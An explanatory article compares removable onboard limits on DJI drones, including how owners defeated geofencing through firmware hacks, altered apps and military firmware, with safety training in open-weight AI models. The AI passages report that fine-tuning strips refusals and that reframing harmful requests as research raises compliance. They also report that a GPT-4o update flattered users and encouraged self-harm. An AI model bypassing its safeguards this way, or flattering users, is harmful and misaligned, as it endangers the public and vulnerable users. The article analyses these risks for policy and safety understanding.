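# Removal of built-in limits by the owner of a drone or an AI model

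## What is an onboard limit, and who is able to remove it?

An onboard limit is a restriction that a device or computer program enforces on itself. Many consumer drones have had one that stops the motors from starting beside an airport runway. Language models, the AI systems that answer questions and write text, also have such limits. For example, a model downloaded to a private computer will often refuse to help with a weapon, even though no company is monitoring the conversation. In both cases, the person restricted by the limit owns the drone or computer and can often remove the limit.

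Fortune (2015) described the version of the drone's flight limit that DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, was then introducing. The drone works out its position from GPS satellites and compares it with a stored map of no-fly zones. Near a restricted area, the pilot sees a warning in the phone app, and the drone will not cross the boundary. Engineers call this geofencing. A geofence is a hard limit if it blocks the flight, and a warning if it only shows a message that the pilot can dismiss. The instructions are partly in the app and partly in the drone's firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware.

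A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and contains no such map. A computer combines the weights with the words of a request to produce an answer. The maker sets the weights through training, adjusting them little by little to bring the model's output closer to what the maker wants. Most of the model's knowledge comes from a long first stage of training on enormous amounts of text. Safety training follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international panel of experts, describes two common forms of it: rewarding answers that human judges prefer, and training the model on attempts to draw harmful answers out of it. After safety training, the model is likely to refuse a request for weapon instructions. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Businesses use it to adapt a model to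 legal drafting or medical notes, but it can also undo safety training.

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026) suggests how much depends on that training. It reports a trial in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models gave to harmful requests. Overall, 57 percent of the answers were full refusals. Two of the 27 were stripped models, meaning that someone other than the maker had removed their refusals. They complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

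### Maker, owner, user and public

The maker is the company that built the device or trained the model. It sets the limits and can also remove them. In January 2025, DJI updated its flight apps to turn its American no-fly zones into warnings, including on drones it had already sold (DJI, 2025).

"Owner" here has a broader meaning than in law: anyone with lasting physical or technical control of the device or the weights, whether lawful or not. A thief who copies a company's secret weights is therefore also an owner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed public case of such a theft was known as of December 2025, but the report warned that a thief could remove the safeguards from the most capable models.

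Many people use a limited product without owning it in this sense, such as an employee who flies the company's drone or a customer who types into a chatbot. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so everyone else is only a user. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, and everyone who downloads them is an owner. *Guardrails Under Test* notes, however, that a model with 2.8 trillion weights is too large for the hardware anyone has at home, but that a business with enough machines could remove its limits and sell access to it. The business would then be the owner, and its customers would be users who had not needed to remove anything themselves.

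Users can sometimes get past a limit that they cannot remove. In the Tech Against Terrorism trial, changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent, with the technical content unchanged. Practitioners call deliberate tricks like this jailbreaks. A jailbreak leaves the limit in place for the next user, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for jailbreaks and close the accounts of users who try them. No such company oversees an owner who has removed the limit.

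The public is everyone misuse could hurt. The FAA (2026), the American aviation regulator, said that unsafe drone flights endanger other aircraft, first responders and people on the ground, and that the operator is responsible for knowing the rules. Bystanders have no say in what the owner does to the product, but they can benefit from an outside layer, which is a safeguard that someone other than the owner runs on equipment the owner does not control. Examples include radar that detects drones around an airport and a chemical supplier's vetting of its customers, which works the same way whatever AI model a buyer has consulted.

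### Three kinds of owner

People in American aviation often describe troublesome drone pilots as "clueless, careless and criminal". DRONELIFE (2019), a trade site, objected that the phrase plays up a fear with no statistical basis and leads to heavy-handed regulation, which people who already ignore simple rules will also ignore. Zoldi's *Hammer and Nails* still used the phrase in 2026 to explain a new FAA enforcement policy. The objection is fair when the phrase is used to describe drone pilots in general, but it applies less when the phrase is used to sort those who break a rule. EASA (2021), the European Union's aviation safety agency, made a similar distinction when it attributed drone incidents at airports to people unaware of the trouble they cause, people who mean to disrupt, such as activists, and, at the extreme, criminals or terrorists.

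EASA's list divides people by motive and omits the pilot who knows the rule but ignores it. For a removable limit, the amount of work an owner will do to remove it matters more. An unaware owner does none because he doesn't know a rule exists. He may have a new drone, for example, and not realize that the field lies under an approach path. A casual owner knows or suspects the rule and breaks it when that is easy. She may want a picture of a stadium or be curious what a model will say, and she might run a tool someone else made, but she won't put much time into removing the limit. A determined owner will study the product, pay a specialist or buy a different product. Determined owners don't necessarily have bad intent, since some people remove limits as a hobby or for research, and they aren't necessarily skilled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar line for models between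 the many users who lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards and the highly motivated malicious actors who are the concern.

### Why a check cannot bind whoever controls the machine

A check is a computation. It takes an input, such as a position and a map or the words of a request, and produces a result that the rest of the product acts on. When the check runs on the owner's machine, the owner physically possesses the stored instructions or numbers, whatever feeds them, and the point where the result takes effect. Changing any of these changes what the product does, so the owner can make the check always permit the action or skip it altogether. The maker can add another check to guard the first, but it runs on the same machine, so the owner can change or skip it too. The maker can therefore only make removal harder, and the check limits the owner only while changing it takes more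 effort than the owner is willing to make.

People in computer security reached this conclusion long before camera drones were sold. According to Johansson's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, Scott Culp wrote Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security* in 2000. Three of the laws are versions of this conclusion: anyone who changes the ones and zeroes of an operating system changes its behaviour, anyone with unrestricted physical access to a computer controls it, and an untrustworthy administrator "can negate every other security measure". Culp was thinking mostly of an intruder at somebody else's computer, and he recommended locked rooms and careful hiring. Neither helps with an onboard limit, because the untrusted administrator is the lawful owner and has the machine at home.

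Schneier's *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* discusses copy protection, e-mail that deletes itself and measures against cheating in online games, all of which rely on a program on the customer's computer to restrain the customer. He argued that any countermeasure works against the average user, but that a skilled attacker can always take the program apart and disable the security code, and the manufacturer can only make this harder. He cited a Stephen King e-book that was circulating without protection two days after its release. He also noted that one skilled person can write a tool that anyone can use, so owners without that skill can remove the protection too.

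Schneier went further and wrote that adequate protection was impossible in principle, which is hard to reconcile with his own remark that secure hardware might slow professionals by a few years. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is more careful. It proposes comparing the work needed to get round a mechanism, its "work factor", with the resources of the attacker. The example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Somebody who has to type each of them at a terminal will probably give up, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second, so the password is adequate only against the first attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that for many mechanisms nobody can calculate the work factor, and this applies to both drones and models, because defeating the mechanism depends on finding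 a mistake in its design and nobody can say how long that will take.

The same paper distinguishes security from features that only prevent mistakes. Such features may give just enough control that any breach is probably deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that these features provide security. DJI has similarly described its zones as a voluntary feature to keep operators from entering restricted airspace by accident.

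### Tamper resistance as a cost

Tamper resistance is the amount of work it takes to remove a limit while keeping the product useful. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, used an IBM scale that ranks attackers by their skills and resources: clever outsiders with modest equipment, knowledgeable insiders with specialist training and tools, and funded organisations that can assemble whole teams. For them, the critical question was whether an attacker could get unsupervised access to the device. A bank that keeps its security equipment in a watched computer room can manage with fairly simple protection, but a pay-TV company needs more because it sends smartcards to strangers' homes. Makers of drones and open-weight models are in the same position as the pay-TV company, since they also give their products to people they can't supervise.

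Similar chips can also have very different histories because their owners have different motives for breaking into them. Anderson remarked elsewhere that a phone's owner has no real reason to break into the SIM card, which mainly identifies the phone to the network, but that the problem is more serious with pay-TV.

Anderson and Kuhn offered evidence from commercial chips and nuclear weapons. A European signals agency had called one family of chips the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn extracted the secrets of one of them in a student laboratory in under three months, using an ordinary computer and about $300 worth of extra equipment. Large nuclear warheads have code locks buried deep inside and mechanisms that ruin the weapon if a thief interferes. The American military considered the locks insufficient for small, simple weapons, so it added containers that sense tampering. Armed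 forces guard the whole arsenal. This sort of protection costs orders of magnitude more than even major banks would be willing to pay. A senior official confirmed to Anderson and Kuhn that an opponent with enough skill and motive will get at whatever a chip holds, and that its designers can only "impose cost and delay".

Certification bodies have since adopted point systems for rating attacks, with more points for harder ones. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers products such as the tachographs that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. These devices, too, restrain the people who use them. Evaluators score an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples, equipment and opportunity it requires. They give separate scores for working out the attack and for repeating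 it on another unit, assuming that a different person repeats it from a written script.

| What the attack needs (easiest / hardest level) | Points for working it out | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / over a month | 0 / 5 | 0 / 7 |
| Expertise: layman / experts in several fields | 0 / 5 | 0 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the product: public / sensitive design details | 0 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
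| Samples: non-functional / fully operational | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |

Points are not comparable between schemes. The general method from which the specialised ones derive gives up to 19 points for time alone, according to slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body. The division into two columns is more useful here. Suppose experts take more than a month to defeat a limit, then publish a tool that a layman can run in under an hour. Certifiers add the two columns together, so the experts' work still counts towards the rating. But a casual owner only has to repeat the attack, which scores zero for time and expertise.

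### Where a drone and a file of weights differ

A drone's maker can lock the code inside it, for instance by building the aircraft to accept only firmware that carries the maker's cryptographic signature. Defeating the lock on one drone leaves the others locked. A published tool makes the next one easier to unlock, but someone still has to apply it to each aircraft. After a sale, the maker can still change the drone through updates, as long as the owner installs them.

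Model weights cannot be locked in a comparable way once the owner has the plain file, because the owner's computer has to read the numbers to run the model. The nearest equivalent to a drone's geofence is a separate filter that screens requests and answers, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable. Trained refusals are stored in the same numbers as the model's abilities, so removing them means changing the weights rather than deleting a separate module. The work this takes varies with the model and the method, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. The official told Anderson and Kuhn something similar about chips thirty years earlier.

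Copying increases the difference between drones and AI models. Once one person has removed a model's limits, others can download the finished file without needing a script or knowing how the removal works. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

The maker of an open-weight model also cannot take back a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could go back to the previous version because the model ran on its own servers. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models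 as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. Hosting sites can still take down a dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers that a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

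## How did DJI's drones enforce no-fly zones, and how did owners get round them?

Some owners spent years removing the no-fly zones from their DJI drones, so the company tried to keep the zones in place by frequently updating drones it had already sold.

DJI introduced its no-fly zones in 2013. It told Hunterbrook Media, for *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, that it had done so voluntarily, when mass-produced small drones were new and regulators needed time to write rules. In January 2015 a DJI Phantom crashed in the grounds of the White House, and DJI then blocked flights around Washington. That summer, drones flew close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport three days in a row, and Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near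 Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) describes the larger system that DJI announced that November and quotes a lawyer, Kevin Pomfret, who saw it as an industry attempt to "maybe hold off on draconian legislation". The FAA does not require manufacturers to build in geofencing, so DJI decided where the zones lay and how strict they were.

DJI called the new system GEO, short for Geospatial Environment Online. The basic check stayed the same, but the stored map could now include temporary restrictions, such as those over a forest fire or a stadium during a match. A company called AirMap supplied the data on these restrictions. Pilots could also unlock some of the zones if they had a legitimate reason to fly there.

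### Four classes of zone

*Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) describes the four classes of zone that DJI used.

| Class | What happened | How a pilot could fly anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The app showed a message | Carry on |
| Enhanced warning | The app showed a message and restricted the flight | Override the restriction in the app |
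| Authorization | The app showed a message and restricted the flight | Override it with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | The app showed a message and the drone would not fly there | Ask DJI for an unlock |

Only the restricted class was a true hard limit. An enhanced warning kept the drone on the ground until the pilot responded, but anyone could respond, and no one checked their reason. When DJI stopped enforcing its American no-fly zones in January 2025, it moved them into the enhanced warning class.

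A drone inside a restricted zone could not take off, and one that reached the border from outside slowed down and hovered there. If a drone got into the zone, it began to land by itself. DJI, quoted by Hunterbrook Media, explained that the pilot could then steer it sideways but could not make it climb. Other zones only limited how high a drone could fly. A manual for one of DJI's commercial models lists national borders and power stations among the places with zones, and recommends updating the firmware to keep the restrictions current.

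That advice mattered most for temporary zones. The drone's stored map could include permanent zones, such as those around airports, but the drone needed an internet connection before the flight to get a new restriction, such as one around a wildfire. On 9 January 2025, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, in airspace that the FAA had temporarily closed. DJI had not yet switched its American zones to warnings. A missing update could explain how the drone got there without any tampering.

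### How a pilot obtained an unlock

In 2015, a pilot could register to unlock a no-fly zone with a phone number and a credit card. These identified the pilot but did not show that an airport or regulator had agreed to the flight. DJI called this a self-authorizing mechanism with a "minimally-invasive accountability system". The pilot decided whether to fly, and DJI had a record of who had made the decision. This suited, for instance, an airline that wanted to inspect its own planes with a drone.

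To fly in a restricted zone, a pilot needed a custom unlock, which required sending DJI proof of permission, rather than a self unlock, which took only a verified account and a few clicks (Drone Pilot Ground School, 2026). In the United States, the proof could come from LAANC, the FAA's system for approving drone flights in controlled airspace. A pilot who already had the FAA's permission therefore still had to wait for DJI's. According to DroneDJ (2025), DJI planned to close the unlock request service by early 2026, as it turned its remaining no-fly zones outside the United States into warnings.

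A drone defence specialist wrote in Commercial UAV News that the zones never prevented anyone from flying in restricted airspace, because a pilot could get a code in a few extra steps or use a software or hardware hack. This is true of determined owners, but it is less convincing for casual owners, who may give up when a drone won't start. DJI could also refuse a request for a code.

### The shape of an airport zone in 2017

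Around an airport, DJI combined a ban on flying with a limit on height. Wallace and colleagues describe the version in DJI's 2017 documents. In the middle was a circle in which drones could not fly at all, with a radius that depended on the size and shape of the airport. Outside it a drone could fly, but only below a ceiling that began at 20 m and rose outwards at an angle of 15 degrees, like the side of a very wide funnel. If *d* is the distance in metres past the edge of the inner circle, then

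ceiling = 20 + *d* × tan 15°

up to a maximum of 500 m, which was also the greatest height that DJI's software allowed anywhere. The tangent of 15 degrees is about 0.268, so the ceiling rose by roughly 27 m for every 100 m of distance. At 500 m past the inner edge it was 20 + 500 × 0.268, or about 154 m. At 1 km it was about 288 m. Wallace and colleagues put the outer edge of the zone at one mile, where the formula gives about 451 m rather than 500 m, so at least one of the published figures is probably rounded.

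American rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet (about 122 m). DJI's ceiling rose above that height about 380 m beyond the inner circle, so a pilot farther out could break the law without reaching DJI's limit.

DJI's circular zones also fitted the movements of aircraft badly. A landing aircraft usually descends at about 3 degrees along the line of the runway, and Wallace and colleagues calculate that it is about 387 feet (118 m) up when it is 1.4 miles from the start of the runway. DJI's ceiling rose to that height less than 400 m beyond the inner circle. Unless that circle covered the approach, a drone could hover in the path of landing aircraft with its limits intact. The circle was as strict at the sides of the runway, where aircraft don't normally descend, as at the ends.

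DJI later changed its zones to more precise polygons, according to its *Airport GEO Zones*, and based the airport ones on the international standard for keeping obstacles away from runways. Coptrz's *Understanding and Unlocking GEO Zones on Your DJI Drone*, a dealer's guide, gives typical dimensions. Drones could not fly in a rectangle 1.2 km wide that ran the length of the runway and 3 km past each end, and for a further 3.6 km they could fly no higher than 60 m. An aircraft descending at 3 degrees is about 157 m up when it is 3 km from the runway, so the rectangle covered the lowest part of the descent, and the ceiling beyond it kept drones nearly 100 m below the aircraft.

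### The trade in modifications

By 2017, owners could pay to have these limits removed. IBTimes UK reported on a Russian company that charged $200 to remove the 500 m height limit from a DJI Mavic, and $550 for a replacement circuit board that removed the no-fly zones, height limit and speed limits from a Phantom. The company's website showed customers' flights, including a screenshot of a drone that had apparently reached 1,713 m over Moscow.

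The list of modifications suggests that owners wanted more than the ability to fly near airports. Customers could also start the drone with a very cold battery, use batteries from other manufacturers, climb and descend faster, and escape the tighter European rules on radio power, which reduce a drone's range. *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo* (Murison, 2017) reported that many owners were protesting against a system they considered unjust, and that many also liked taking on the industry leader and publicly exposing its security flaws. DRONELIFE mentioned reports of contests for the best high-altitude photograph.

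The Russian company defended its business by saying that limits should follow local laws. That argument is reasonable when DJI has drawn a no-fly zone too wide or a pilot with permission can't get an unlock, but it is a poor defence of selling the removal of a 500 m ceiling, at least in the United States, where the rules generally allow only about a quarter of that height.

According to Neowin's *DJI updates its drones to defend against Russian software*, other hackers soon reverse-engineered the company's software and released it for free. Instructions spread on video sites, social media and drone forums, so even owners who would never have paid $200 could remove the limits.

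DJI responded that July with new firmware that closed the weaknesses, and drones with the vulnerable firmware updated themselves when they next went online. Super Punch's *DJI Is Locking Down Its Drones Against a Growing Army* (2017), a blog post of 10 July that quotes the technology site Motherboard, reported that DJI had also begun to take the old versions off its servers. On 1 August DJI said that the update fixed the reported problems and that it would deal with later modifications in the same way, without announcing each one. It also warned that a modified drone could fly unstably and would lose its warranty. Christian Struwe, DJI's head of public policy in Europe, described the safety systems as "advisory" and meant to help "the average responsible person". They could serve that purpose even if some skilled owners removed them.

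### What signatures and version blocks do

A maker can control which firmware its drones run by signing the firmware. The maker keeps a secret number, the private key, and builds a matching public key into every drone. To sign an update, the maker runs the whole file through a function that reduces it to a short string of digits, called a hash. It then uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. The drone computes the hash of the file it receives and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If someone has changed the file, even by one digit of a coordinate in the map of zones, the hash is different, so the signature doesn't match and the drone rejects the file. An owner who reads the public key out of the drone still can't sign a changed file, because that key can only check signatures.

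The signature check rules out the simplest kind of removal, in which the owner edits the firmware and loads it back. The owner has to find a mistake either in the part of the drone that checks signatures or in firmware that has passed the check. Signed firmware can still contain mistakes, because a signature proves only that the file came from the maker.

A signature on the firmware may also not protect its settings. DJI described the 2017 modifications as unauthorized changes to flight control parameters, which are stored values, such as a maximum height, that the firmware reads as it runs. If the signed firmware accepts a higher maximum from somebody who shouldn't be able to set it, the drone can fly higher while every signature remains valid.

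After a maker corrects a mistake in its firmware, an owner can bring the mistake back by reinstalling the old version, which still has a valid signature. Makers therefore program devices to record the newest version they have installed and reject anything older. The Russian company's price list included the ability to return to older firmware, which shows that such a block was worth having and that it could fail. Taking the old files off DJI's servers also helped, because an owner then had to find a copy that somebody had kept.

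These measures made removing the limits a recurring task. Each fix could force hackers to start again, and an owner who wanted both the latest features and no limits had to wait for them to succeed. But updates could reach only drones that went online, so an owner who was happy with an old, modified drone could keep it offline and do nothing more. DJI could also fix only the mistakes it had learned about, often because somebody had already published a way to exploit them.

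### Checks by DJI's servers

Part of the geofencing was in the phone app, so owners could alter the app instead of the firmware. In 2020, after security researchers had criticised how one of its apps updated itself, DJI described its response to altered apps in a statement reproduced in DroneXL's *DJI's response to the security weakness reported in the NY Times*. When DJI's systems detected an unofficial version of the app, such as one with the geofencing removed, they notified the user and required them to download the latest official one. If the user did not agree, DJI disabled the altered app.

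A check like this is stronger than one that runs entirely on the phone, because the owner can't change what is on DJI's server. But the phone still has to apply the server's response, so the owner can try to remove this check from the phone along with the no-fly zones. A phone without a connection also can't receive the response.

A server can reliably withhold only what it supplies, such as a closed chatbot's answers. A drone doesn't need a server to fly, because it has its own motors, battery, radio and navigation. DJI could have required a server's permission for every flight, but that would have made its drones much less useful to pilots, who often fly where there is no phone signal. Official unlocks did depend on DJI, but a pilot who had removed the zones no longer needed one.

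DJI's control over updates also had a drawback for honest owners, because a maker that can replace an app to restore its limits can replace it for other reasons. Fortune's *World's Biggest Drone Maker Tries to Fix Security Flaw* (2017) reported that programmers had found a way for DJI's apps to change after installation without Apple or Google reviewing the new code. DJI removed the code that allowed this, and its spokesman said the company was searching for anything else it didn't know about. River Loop Security's *Security Questions Regarding the Recent DJI Go 4 App* (2021) found that DJI had released several different files under the same version number, all with its valid signature, so users could not tell from the number that the app had changed.

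DJI replied in 2020 that the weaknesses the researchers had found were hypothetical, that nobody had shown evidence of their use, and that the update function was a safety measure against hacked apps. Forced updates are an effective way to replace altered software on phones that are online, but they require owners to trust DJI with whatever it installs next. DJI did not require this trust from its government customers, whose drones sent it no data and received updates only through an offline process. DJI therefore could not remotely restore a limit that one of those customers had removed.

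### The "1001" firmware

The largest known effort to remove DJI's limits came from the war in Ukraine. DJI opposes military use of its drones and has stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine, but both armies use DJI drones bought through third parties. In July 2023 a Russian volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, began to publicise tools for soldiers. Within weeks it had produced modified firmware called "1001" for the Mavic 3, a folding quadcopter common on both sides.

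The first version of the firmware removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, according to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*. It also let the drone fly without satellite positioning, which protects it from false satellite signals broadcast by an enemy. And it turned off the identification signal that DJI's drones send out, which hid them from AeroScope, a DJI receiver that shows where a drone and its pilot are. This signal was probably a bigger problem for soldiers than the no-fly zones, because it revealed their position. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that the firmware allowed larger batteries.

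To get the group's firmware, which removed DJI's limits, soldiers had to take or send their drones to a service centre. Staff there installed it from a laptop, known as a terminal, that received new versions from the group's server. The group did not put the firmware on the internet, and Shakirov thinks this was to keep it from Russian civilians and the Ukrainian army. The group prevented leaks better than the sellers of 2017 had, but there were still occasional reports of leaked copies.

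The number of drones they modified is uncertain. The developers claimed more than 90,000 by August 2024, about 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. DroneXL reported that Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military, doubted the first figure, and that no one outside the group could verify it. Shakirov considers the numbers plausible. An increase from 100,000 in mid-August 2024 to 200,000 in early March 2025 is about 500 drones a day, or one or two a day for each of more than 400 service centres. This shows only that the network could have done the work. The number of centres also comes from the group, and it is unclear whether the group counted a drone again when it returned for a newer version. Even if the true total were a tenth of the claim, about 20,000 drones would have lost their limits by March 2025.

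In July 2025 someone broke into the group's servers, put a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. The group told the service centres to disconnect their terminals. It later said it had checked the firmware installed during the previous week and found no changes. No one claimed responsibility, though Shakirov thought Ukrainian intelligence was a reasonable guess. He estimated that each day of the interruption could prevent 500 to 560 drones from being modified, but noted that Russian forces had other modified firmware they could use. Distributing the firmware through the terminals had given the group control over it, but also let an attacker stop distribution from a single place. Drones that already had the firmware did not need the servers and could keep flying without limits.

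### The altered app of October 2026

Removing the limits was also becoming cheaper for civilians. In October 2026 an altered copy of DJI Fly, the company's app for consumer drones, was circulating in China. 网易's *盗版大疆APP宣称可关闭GPS、解除120米限高，大疆回应* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase, reported that sellers charged 3 to 10 yuan for it (at most about $1.50) and that it was also available for free. Official app stores did not carry it. The sellers said it removed the no-fly messages, turned off the identification broadcast and raised the height limit in some areas from 120 m to 500 m.

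A reporter tested the altered app in a no-fly zone in Fuzhou. The drone could not take off with the official software. When the reporter used the altered app to disable satellite positioning, the drone took off, and its camera and controls worked normally. This was a single test, and it did not cover the sellers' claims about height and identification. But it is better evidence than a seller's video because it compared the drone with and without the modification in the same zone. It also shows that DJI was still enforcing at least some no-fly zones in China months after it had begun turning them into warnings in other countries.

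The altered app left the drone without a position to compare with the map, so it did not have to disable the comparison itself. A maker could respond by keeping the drone on the ground whenever it has no satellite fix, but this would also stop people from flying indoors or between tall buildings, where reception is poor.

The developers had built their app from an older version of DJI Fly. Old software is a common problem because it remains genuine and usable after the maker has replaced it. DJI had said in 2020 that it disabled altered apps, so either its check did not cover this one or the developers had removed the check along with the no-fly zones.

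Other sellers charged more because they offered help. 俞 (2026) reported in *无人机闯入浦东机场管制空域，“黑飞”背后衍生黑灰产业链*, a Beijing News article, that Shanghai police had arrested a man who wrote his own removal software for DJI drones and installed it for buyers remotely. He had made more than 50,000 yuan from over 400 sales, or roughly 125 yuan each. His customers paid less than a tenth of the $200 the Russian company had charged in 2017, and they didn't need to understand the software.

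DJI responded to the modifications of 2017 with new firmware. In October 2026, it reportedly warned users not to download unverified control software, which evades airspace supervision, can lead to crashes and collisions, and may make them legally liable. Sellers faced legal risk too. 新华网's *网警侦破非法破解无人机案件，依法严惩“黑飞”幕后推手* (2026) reported that in June a Shenzhen court had sentenced a man to eight months in prison for removing the limits from drones and reselling them.

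## Why did DJI replace enforced no-fly zones with warnings?

By 2026, American pilots had little need for a modified app to enter a no-fly zone, because DJI had stopped enforcing the zones. It announced the change on 13 January 2025 and began rolling it out the same day.

### What changed and what stayed

DJI replaced its own map of American zones with FAA data and turned the restricted zones into enhanced warning zones, so a pilot can now dismiss the alert and fly on. The update covered most of DJI's consumer and enterprise drones. According to DJI, pilots had to connect the app to the internet and accept the new data when prompted, so those who didn't presumably kept the old zones.

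DJI kept the alerts, and the law did not change. A pilot who wants to fly in controlled airspace near an airport still needs the FAA's authorization, but no longer needs DJI's.

Parts of Europe had been through the same change a year earlier. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI updates geospatial zone system, aligns with EASA and national aviation regulations* lists the first countries as Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Lithuania, Switzerland and the UK. DJI dates the start to January 2024. It added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June and scheduled the remaining EU countries for January 2025, the same month as the United States. European law gave DJI a reason to change its map, because drone makers there must let users download and see the zones that national aviation authorities publish. But this rule does not in itself require makers to stop blocking flights in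 those zones.

### DJI's reasons

Three days after the American announcement, DJI published a longer defence of the change, and the first reason it gave was operator responsibility. Regulators worldwide hold a drone's operator responsible for obeying the rules, and DJI argued that warnings respect this principle because they leave the decision to the pilot. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* includes an FAA statement confirming that DJI described the law correctly. Yet DJI had blocked flights for more than a decade without relieving any pilot of responsibility. A regulator could reasonably want both legal responsibility, which determines whom to punish after a bad flight, and a hard limit, which prevents the flight. Popular Science suggested that DJI might also benefit from leaving the choice to pilots, since it could then avoid blame when a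 drone flew where it shouldn't.

DJI also pointed out that regulators had had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and had chosen not to. That left DJI free to drop the zones, but it doesn't explain why DJI wanted to, since there was no mandate when it introduced them either.

DJI may have dropped the enforced no-fly zones because they had lost much of their political value. In 2015, with a geofencing bill before the Senate, DJI could hope that a voluntary system would hold off stricter laws. Regulators then chose other tools, which DJI listed in its defence: LAANC approvals, training and Remote ID, a radio broadcast that works like a number plate. That left DJI with less to gain from policing its customers. However, DJI did not mention that owners of drones under 250 grams can switch Remote ID off, even though the no-fly zones had applied to those drones too (Engadget, *DJI will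 no longer block US users from flying drones*, 2025).

The delays were a better reason for the change. Even after an instant LAANC approval, a pilot had to wait for someone at DJI to review the unlock request by hand. DJI said this was hardest on commercial pilots and on public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. The delays also fell on people who followed the rules, since a determined owner could remove the zones instead of applying.

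Still, this is only a reason to let approved pilots through, and DJI removed the block for everyone. It could have kept the block and lifted it automatically for any pilot with a LAANC approval, which is already a digital record. That system would have taken work to build and maintain, and it would not have helped pilots who got permission another way. DJI did not discuss this option when it defended the change.

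Finally, DJI's airport zones followed an international standard, and their boundaries did not always match the FAA's. DJI's limits might block a flight where the FAA had no objection, or a pilot might see no zone on DJI's map and wrongly conclude that the flight needed no authorization. Using the FAA's data corrects both errors.

The new map made DJI's old kind of enforcement harder to justify, unless DJI blocked only the places where almost nobody may fly. Pilots with approval may fly in much of the airspace that the FAA controls, so blocking all of it would have prevented a great many lawful flights and given DJI even more unlock requests to review.

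Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, tried to reassure critics by saying that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk" (PetaPixel, *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely*, 2025). DJI gave no figures to support this claim. The change had then been in effect for about a year in the first countries and seven months in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg. Serious collisions are rare, so a year without one would be expected whether or not the zones had been preventing any.

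### Was it education or enforcement?

DJI titled its defence *DJI's GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool* and wrote that this had always been true. The description fits most of the system. Pilots could override three of the four classes of zone themselves, and in 2017 a DJI official had called the safety features advisory. DJI also could not fine anyone or revoke a licence, so it never enforced the law as the FAA does.

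The description does not suit the restricted zones, which blocked flights. A pilot can learn from a message, but a block matters only when the pilot has seen the message and still wants to fly. When DJI promoted the system, it emphasized blocking flights and protecting sites. In 2015 it told Fortune that a drone would "by default, not fly into or take off in" places that raised safety or security concerns. When it later brought a more precise version to 32 European countries, it promised in the headline of its press release to "Enhance Protection of European Airports and Facilities".

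DJI's 2025 defence is also inconsistent on this point. DJI wrote that the change "gives back control to operators", which implies that the old system had taken control from them. It would be fairer to say that DJI built a system mainly to inform pilots and added enforcement for the most sensitive places, then removed the enforcement in January 2025 and kept the information.

### Critics and the threatened ban

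The best-known critic was Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy. He wrote on X that there was "substantial evidence" over the years that automatic, risk-based geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He thought the change could have an enormous impact, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

Schulman's worry needs some qualification, because a pilot who didn't know about a restriction can learn of it from the new warning and turn back. Warnings don't stop pilots who tap through them without reading, or casual rule-breakers who read them and carry on, whereas the old zones stopped both. How much the change matters therefore depends on how many pilots heed the warnings, and neither Schulman nor DJI gave a figure for that.

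The timing made the reaction worse. Americans had reported more than 5,000 drone sightings in a few weeks of late 2024. Many were probably airliners, satellites or planets, but on 20 December the FAA temporarily banned drones over 51 utility sites in New Jersey and New York. Popular Science said DJI's decision could add to the alarm and to the hostility the company already faced in Washington.

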